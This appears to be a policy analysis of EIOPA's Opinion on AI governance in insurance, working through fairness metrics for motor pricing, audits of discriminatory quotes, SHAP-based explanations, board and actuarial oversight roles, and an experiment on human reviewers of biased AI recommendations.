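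Boosted trees make the problem harder because, as EIOPA warned in 2023, complex algorithms can find non-linear combinations of many variables. A model might predict a driver's sex fairly well from the combination of car type, occupation and annual mileage, even if each variable would pass the test in footnote 13 on its own. The motor insurer therefore has to check the model's prices as well as its list of variables.

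### Five fairness metrics

For checking outcomes, EIOPA lists five fairness metrics in Annex I. In motor pricing, the favourable outcome would be a low price.

| Metric | What has to be equal | Example in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of each group that gets the favourable outcome | Invitations to job interviews |
| Calibration | How often a positive or a negative prediction turns out to be right in each group | Medical diagnosis |
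| Equalised odds | The share of low-risk drivers who get the low price, and the share of high-risk drivers who get the high price | Screening of job applications |
| Equalised opportunities | Only the share of low-risk drivers who get the low price | Online marketing of insurance |
| Individual fairness | The treatment of similar individuals, whatever their group | The same premium for the same risk |

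Only the last example is about the price of insurance. Two of the others concern recruitment, where AI screening is high-risk and therefore outside the Opinion. The example for equalised odds is also misleading. The annex describes the metric as giving men and women equal chances of an interview, which is demographic parity. Equalised odds requires equal chances only among equally suitable candidates.

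The metrics can conflict with each other and with pricing by risk. Take two groups, A and B, with 1,000 drivers each. Low-risk drivers cost 400 euros a year and high-risk drivers 800. In group A 80% are low-risk, and in group B 50%. If the insurer knows each driver's risk and charges exactly what the driver costs, the average premiums are:

- group A: 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 800 = 480 euros
- group B: 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 800 = 600 euros

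In this example, 80% of drivers in A and 50% in B get the low price, which violates demographic parity. To equalise the rates, the insurer could give the low price to 300 high-risk drivers in B. Each of them would then pay 400 euros less than they cost the insurer, leaving a shortfall of 120,000 euros, or 60 euros for each of the 2,000 drivers. If the insurer spreads the shortfall evenly, the low price rises to 460 euros and the high price to 860. Both groups then pay 540 euros on average, but high-risk drivers pay either 460 or 860 euros for the same risk.

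| Metric | Pricing by risk | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails: 80% against 50% get the low price | Met: 80% in both groups |
| Calibration | Met | Fails: of those with the low price, 100% in A but 62.5% in B are low-risk |
| Equalised odds | Met | Fails: 100% of high-risk drivers in A but 40% in B get the high price |
| Equalised opportunities | Met | Met |
| Individual fairness | Met | Fails: 460 or 860 euros for the same risk |

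Competition would make the equal rates hard to sustain. A rival that priced strictly by risk could undercut both prices by charging 400 and 800 euros. The insurer would keep only the 300 subsidised drivers and lose 340 euros a year on each.

Pricing by risk does well in the table only because the insurer knows everyone's risk perfectly. Real models make mistakes, and then calibration and equalised odds usually conflict too when groups differ in average risk. Suppose a model is calibrated, so that in both groups 90% of the drivers with the low price are truly low-risk and 60% of those with the high price are truly high-risk. These percentages fit the number of low-risk drivers in each group only if 800 drivers in A and 200 in B get the low price. Then 90% of the low-risk drivers in A get it (720 of 800), but only 36% of those in B (180 of 500). Low-risk drivers in B would have a reasonable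 complaint, and an insurer that reported only calibration would not notice the difference.

Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to delete the list of fairness metrics because it saw nothing in it specific to insurance. The Actuarial Association of Europe asked which definition of fairness EIOPA expected firms to use, and warned that using metrics uncritically could mislead. EIOPA kept the list but added a warning that some group metrics "could contradict" actuarial fairness, the principle that customers with the same risk pay the same price. It left the choice of metric to each firm. The association's *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) welcomed the warning and summed up the principle as "equal risk, equal premium".

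A flat price would also satisfy that slogan. If the insurer charged all 2,000 drivers 540 euros, drivers of equal risk would still pay equal premiums, and the two groups would pay the same on average. But premiums would no longer reflect cost, and low-risk drivers would pay 140 euros too much. There are also options in between, such as merging neighbouring price levels. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) studies the effects of such mergers for a stylised motor insurer with eight price levels and three protected groups. Merging can narrow the gaps between groups, but prices then match risk less closely.

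EIOPA was probably right not to impose demographic parity, which would have forced motor insurers to ignore real differences in cost. But because insurers can choose their own fairness metric, two insurers with the same model could report different metrics and both look fair, which would make them hard for a supervisor to compare. A motor insurer has an obvious reason to choose individual fairness, because it can pass almost by definition if it uses its own model to determine who counts as similar.

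### Evidence from motor insurance quotes

The best European evidence of unequal treatment comes from Italy, where customers enter their place of birth to get a quote. In 2014 the Italian supervisor asked insurers to stop using country of birth. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, checked whether insurers had done so. In July 2020 they collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies on a comparison website, using invented drivers who differed in only one respect at a time. They also repeated some queries unchanged to measure random variation.

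The average of the five cheapest quotes was a median of 84 euros higher for drivers born in Ghana than for otherwise identical drivers born in Milan, and 78 euros higher for drivers born in Laos. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so the insurers can hardly have derived that surcharge from claims data. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use birthplace or gender, which Fabris and colleagues took as a sign that insurers do not need them. The same argument would count against an insurer that tried to justify using a proxy as necessary.

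Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit with 7,680 queries in January 2024. Drivers born in Morocco paid a median of 252 euros more than those born in Milan on the five cheapest quotes, and 125 euros more on the cheapest one. For drivers born in China, the differences were 128 and 103 euros. The practice had clearly not ended, but the two audits tested different foreign countries, so they do not show whether the surcharges grew. Neither audit found that women systematically paid more or less than men. Both covered a single comparison website.

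Irish quotes look more like EIOPA's example of location and ethnicity. Byrne, in *Pricing risk* (2024), gathered nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers for drivers in 20 places. He found no gap between quotes for men and women, and no significant effect of changing the driver's name to one associated with another ethnic group. But quotes were higher in areas with more ethnic diversity, which also had more crime, deprivation and fatal accidents. The study therefore cannot show whether location acted as a proxy for ethnicity or reflected a difference in risk.

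Huang and Hooker tried to separate the two with premiums from 34 motor insurers in Illinois. After they controlled for risk and geography, areas with large minority populations still paid 34 to 158 dollars a year more than comparable white areas, at every insurer. They then tested for proxies by running two regressions on the same prices, one with the area's minority status and one without. If the coefficient of a rating factor changes between the two, the factor was partly standing in for minority status. The uncertainty of that change is

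Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2Cov(b₁, b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the two estimates. The usual test treats the regressions as independent and leaves out the last term. But both use the same prices, so the estimates move together and the usual test greatly overstates the uncertainty. It flagged none of the 34 insurers. The corrected test found a statistically significant proxy effect at all 34, and at 16 of them the effect was also large enough to exceed the threshold that Huang and Hooker had set.

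The data are weak because they consist of neighbourhood averages and inferred demographics, a limitation Huang acknowledges in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*. They are also American. The statistical point still matters for the Opinion, because an insurer could monitor its outcomes in good faith with a standard formula and wrongly conclude that it has no problem.

These researchers all saw prices but not the models behind them, so they cannot show that AI caused the differences. An old-fashioned GLM could have produced the same quotes. Huang and Hooker also cite work showing that a fair cost model does not guarantee fair prices, because an insurer may then adjust the premium to what customers will accept. The motor insurer should therefore test the premium that drivers pay after any such adjustment.

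### Redress

Under paragraph 3.16, customers harmed by an AI system should be able to seek redress. EIOPA added in a footnote that existing complaints procedures would normally be enough, so insurers would not usually need a separate one for AI. It also changed "negatively affected" in the draft to "harmed", which covers fewer customers.

A complaints procedure helps only customers who know that they have something to complain about. Researchers discovered the Italian surcharges by comparing thousands of quotes, but a driver born in Morocco sees only his or her own. Commain wanted undertakings to tell customers, before they buy a product, about any AI system involved in it, what data the system uses and how it processes them. EIOPA expects undertakings only to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and, if a customer asks, to explain the system's influence on an important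 decision.

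## Explainability and human oversight

A motor insurer can tell a customer how its model affected a premium only if it can work this out itself. Under paragraph 3.26 of the Opinion, undertakings should ensure that the outcomes of their AI systems "can be meaningfully explained". EIOPA did not define the phrase, and the articles it cites do little to clarify it. Article 20 of the IDD, for example, requires comprehensible information about the insurance product, which is not the same as the reasons for its price.

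The Actuarial Association of Europe had asked whether insurers must always be able to explain a system (an obligation of results) or need only make reasonable efforts to do so. It leaned towards restricting unexplainable models where the stakes for customers are high. EIOPA neither settled the question nor adopted this restriction. Paragraph 3.26 reads like an obligation of results, but paragraph 3.27 then allows exceptions.

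### Ways to explain a model

The simplest way to make pricing explainable is to use a model people can read, such as a generalised linear model (GLM). An insurer can also keep the GLM as its tariff and use boosted trees only to challenge it, for example by finding combinations of factors the GLM misses. Prices then still come from a readable formula, but the insurer gives up any accuracy the formula cannot capture.

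An insurer that wants to price directly with boosted trees can use explanatory tools that work with any model. In a footnote, EIOPA gives LIME and SHAP as examples. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of one customer's data, records the model's price for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP takes the gap between the customer's price and the average price and divides it among the rating factors.

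The February draft named both tools in the main text. The Actuarial Association of Europe worried that this looked like an endorsement and suggested moving them to a footnote, which EIOPA did. EIOPA also accepted the association's point that a statistical explanation can be good enough if the undertaking justifies and documents it. For a fraud detection system, such an explanation might be how often past flags of a certain strength were correct.

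### SHAP on a motor quote

Suppose the insurer quotes a young driver 650 euros, and SHAP breaks the quote down like this:

| Component | Euros |
|---|---|
| Average premium | 500 |
| Young driver | +180 |
| City address | +60 |
| No past claims | −90 |
| Quote | 650 |

The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. SHAP starts from the average premium and reveals the customer's characteristics one at a time. A factor's share is

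share of factor i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of factors already revealed and v(S) is the model's average price given those factors.

The order in which SHAP reveals factors matters when they interact. Suppose youth alone would add 160 euros and a city address alone 40, but the two together add 240 because young city drivers have a particularly high number of accidents. If SHAP reveals age first, age gets 160 and the address 80. If it reveals the address first, the address gets 40 and age 200. Averaging the two orders gives the 180 for age and 60 for the address in the table.

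The shares of a premium that SHAP assigns to each rating factor become uncertain when the factors are correlated. For example, a model might charge drivers with a new licence 180 euros more than average and not use age, in a portfolio where every young driver has a new licence. One version of SHAP fills in unknown factors with values from random customers. It assigns the full 180 euros to the licence and nothing to age, but the model may have to price impossible customers, such as a 19-year-old who has been driving for 20 years. Another version uses only customers who match the driver on the known factors. Being young then implies having a new licence, so age and licence are assigned 90 euros each.

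Both versions add up to the same quote, so the insurer cannot use the total to choose between them. But each would give the customer a different reason for the price. This is a good reason for EIOPA to expect undertakings to document both the assumptions and the limitations of such tools. The draft Opinion covered only the limitations.

SHAP divides the price only among the inputs the model receives. It can show that a city address added 60 euros, but not whether the address is a proxy for ethnicity. If one input is a vendor's risk score for the car, SHAP shows how much the score added to the price, but not how the vendor calculated it.

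### Explanations for different audiences

Under paragraph 3.28, supervisors and auditors should be able to get a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how a system works. A breakdown of one quote does not meet this standard, and EIOPA describes LIME and SHAP in a footnote as tools for local explanations. The table above does not show how premiums change between ages 18 and 80, or for which drivers the model performs badly.

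The motor insurer could get closer to a comprehensive explanation by running SHAP on thousands of quotes and ranking the factors by the average size of their effect, ignoring plus and minus signs. Otherwise, a factor that adds 60 euros for half the drivers and subtracts 60 for the rest would average zero. A comprehensive explanation would presumably also cover the training data, the tests and any adjustment between the model's output and the final premium.

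Commain distinguished between explaining a firm's governance of AI, explaining how a model produces its outputs, and explaining a particular decision. He wanted insurers to aim for all three, but thought it unrealistic to expect every employee to explain a model. Instead, he thought staff who deal with customers should know the firm's general policy on AI and which colleague can answer questions about a decision. This seems sensible for a call centre, where an improvised explanation of a premium could easily be wrong.

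Explanations that customers request should be in "simple, clear and non-technical language". For the 650-euro quote, the insurer could write that the premium is above average mainly because of the driver's age, that the city address raises it a little, and that a record without claims lowers it. The Actuarial Association of Europe supported keeping systems, especially customer-facing ones, out of use if insurers cannot explain them this simply, but EIOPA did not require this.

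The final text also expects insurers to tell intermediaries, "where relevant", when they base a decision on an AI system. The draft had no such sentence. The addition is useful because a broker has legal duties towards the customer and will often be the first to hear a complaint about the price.

Insurance Europe argued that some explanations could do harm, because fraudsters can adapt their claims if an insurer reveals how its fraud detection works. The federation wanted insurers to be free to withhold details of the model and data from certain audiences. It accepted that auditors might still need to know whether the system is safe and performs well, and that a claimant whose claim was rejected might need to know whether they were treated fairly.

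The Opinion contains no exception for fraud detection, but its wording allows for one in practice. An insurer can tell a claimant that software flagged the claim and that an investigator then found a mismatch between the repair invoice and the photographs. This explains the system's influence without disclosing which patterns trigger a flag.

### When nobody can fully explain a system

Insurance Europe also objected that language models are so hard to explain that a strict requirement "could hinder the deployment of generative AI". It asked for more flexibility.

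For systems that process images, video or text, paragraph 3.6 of the Opinion allows undertakings to compensate for a lack of explainability with other measures, such as data governance or human oversight. Paragraph 3.27 adds stronger guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a system can do. The EIOPA draft already allowed this, but the consultation led to a stricter final text, which allows it only where there are "no suitable alternatives".

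The new condition matters most for the motor insurer's pricing model. A GLM is an obvious alternative to boosted trees, and the insurer probably still has one. To rely on the exception, it would have to argue that the GLM is unsuitable, for instance because it misprices certain groups badly. EIOPA did not say how much less accurate an alternative can be and still count as suitable. The insurer would do better to explain the trees with SHAP and document the weaknesses. The exception is a much better fit for a language model that summarises claim files, since no readable formula can produce such a summary.

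Commain proposed a different safeguard in his own response to the consultation. An insurer that cannot explain how a model produces an output should still be able to have people process the same data and compare the results. This works well for claim summaries because a claims handler can read the file. Checking every file would cancel the savings from AI, but checking a regular sample would show how often the system leaves something out.

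The proposed comparison works less well for prices. No actuary can calculate a premium from hundreds of decision trees by hand, so the model would have to be compared with a simpler tariff. If the old GLM gives 590 euros and the new model gives 650, the insurer knows that they disagree but not which is right. EIOPA did not adopt the proposal, though a supervisor could reasonably count such comparisons as part of the "increased human oversight" in paragraph 3.27.

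### Who is responsible for oversight

In the Opinion, human oversight means a structure of responsibilities as well as people who check outputs. Paragraph 3.30 assigns roles for the whole life of a system:

| Role | What EIOPA expects | In the motor insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Answers for the overall use of AI, understands the risks, and sets and communicates the policy | Decides whether to price with machine learning at all |
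| Compliance and audit functions | Verify that the use of AI is legal | Check the model against the IDD and equality law |
| Data protection officer | Verifies that the processing of personal data is legal | Checks the use of drivers' data |
| Actuarial function | Controls the AI systems within its remit | Considers the model in its opinion on underwriting policy |

An insurer may also appoint an AI officer or set up an AI committee, but it does not have to. The table omits the risk-management function, one of the four key functions that Solvency II requires, because EIOPA did not list it. The list is not exhaustive, and an insurer would be unwise to leave its risk managers out, since some AI systems, such as a claims chatbot, are largely outside the actuaries' remit.

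Insurance Europe wanted executive managers, not the board, to define and communicate the AI policy, because boards generally only oversee. EIOPA kept the duty with the board and strengthened the wording from "should be responsible" to "are responsible". The practical difference may be small in some countries, because the Solvency II term, "administrative, management or supervisory body", can refer to a management board made up of executives.

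Commain supported EIOPA on this. In his view, board members don't need to know every system in detail, but personal liability gives them a reason to spend time on the subject. He also noted that small firms might have to outsource roles such as the AI officer, and asked EIOPA to set expectations for this. The final text allows undertakings to outsource oversight functions as long as the entities involved are independent of each other, but the undertakings remain responsible for those functions.

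In a note on the final Opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe's working group on AI welcomed the board's accountability and the explicit role for actuaries. The association had earlier asked whether one person could be both AI officer and data protection officer. The Opinion leaves this open, and a person who held both roles could end up checking a system they had helped to introduce.

### Reviewing each decision or the whole system

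Specialists distinguish between a "human in the loop", who reviews individual decisions, and a "human on the loop", who supervises the system and intervenes when something goes wrong. Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to state that supervision of the system is sufficient. For low-risk applications it wanted automated checks, with people stepping in only for anomalies and important decisions. The Actuarial Association of Europe strongly supported a human in the loop, which it considered essential to people's right to understand or challenge automated decisions.

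In its final Opinion, EIOPA expects insurers to have effective internal controls, escalation procedures and trained staff, all in proportion to the risk. It does not require a person to review each case, but it also does not say that supervising the system is enough.

Staff can hardly review every motor quote individually. An insurer that issues 10,000 quotes a day and spends two minutes on each would need about 42 people working eight hours a day. Instead, the software could hold back any quote that differs from the old tariff by more than, say, 30%, and staff could review those and a random sample. Rejected claims are fewer and each matters more to the customer, so a supervisor might well expect a person to review them individually.

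Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation separately gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist, for instance where such a decision is necessary for a contract, but the customer can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. An automatic refusal of motor cover could plausibly fall under this article, and adding a nominal human reviewer may not prevent that. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

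Insurers say that keeping a "human in the loop" remains a core principle, according to RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a law firm's summary of EIOPA's 2026 survey. The consultancy iason reports from the same survey that insurers are responding to risks such as limited explainability with more human oversight and closer monitoring of outputs. Oversight may become harder, because EIOPA expects agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, to have a greater impact on customer-facing services over the medium term. Such systems give employees fewer chances to check an output before it reaches the customer.

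### Do human reviewers correct a biased system?

Human oversight can make up for opacity only if people notice and correct the system's mistakes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with hiring and lending decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

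The researchers first recruited 528 people as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

Some professionals decided without AI recommendations. Others had recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which did not use those characteristics. Both AIs' recommendations came with explanations, which the researchers produced with LIME and displayed as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

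Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Nor did either AI improve their choices:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Loan repaid by the recommended applicant | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
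| Sums solved by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the recommended applicant | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The table may overstate the benefit of following the AI, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants.

The effect on discrimination was more worrying. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI pushed their choices against Italians. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, also reports that the generic AI turned the bias against men into one against women. The detailed results in the full report show a weaker effect on gender, with this reversal mainly among male professionals. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

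The professionals ignored much of the AI's good advice and still absorbed some of its bias. They could see the minus signs next to "female" or "Italian", which suggests that an explanation alone doesn't lead a reviewer to correct a system. But every participant with an AI saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped a little. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

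The study does not cover insurance, and evidence of this kind is still limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study AI in recruitment, write that comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted decisions remain scarce. The professionals in the experiment got no feedback and had no information about the applicants beyond what the AI had, whereas a real lender can ask for another document. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases, but the experiment gave people little chance to use such judgement.

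The effectiveness of human oversight under the Opinion therefore depends largely on what the reviewer can check. An employee reviewing a quote of 650 euros is in much the same position as the professionals in the experiment, because nobody can tell from one driver's details whether the price is right. The insurer can judge this later from thousands of drivers' claims. Insurance Europe's case for supervising the system is therefore stronger here than the actuaries' case for a human in the loop, provided that the insurer monitors outcomes properly.

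A claims handler who checks a language model's summary has the original file, so reviewing the individual case can catch errors. The handler should not rely on the model's own account of how it wrote the summary. That account is also generated text, and it can sound convincing without describing how the model produced its answer. A page reference for each statement is more useful because the handler can look it up.
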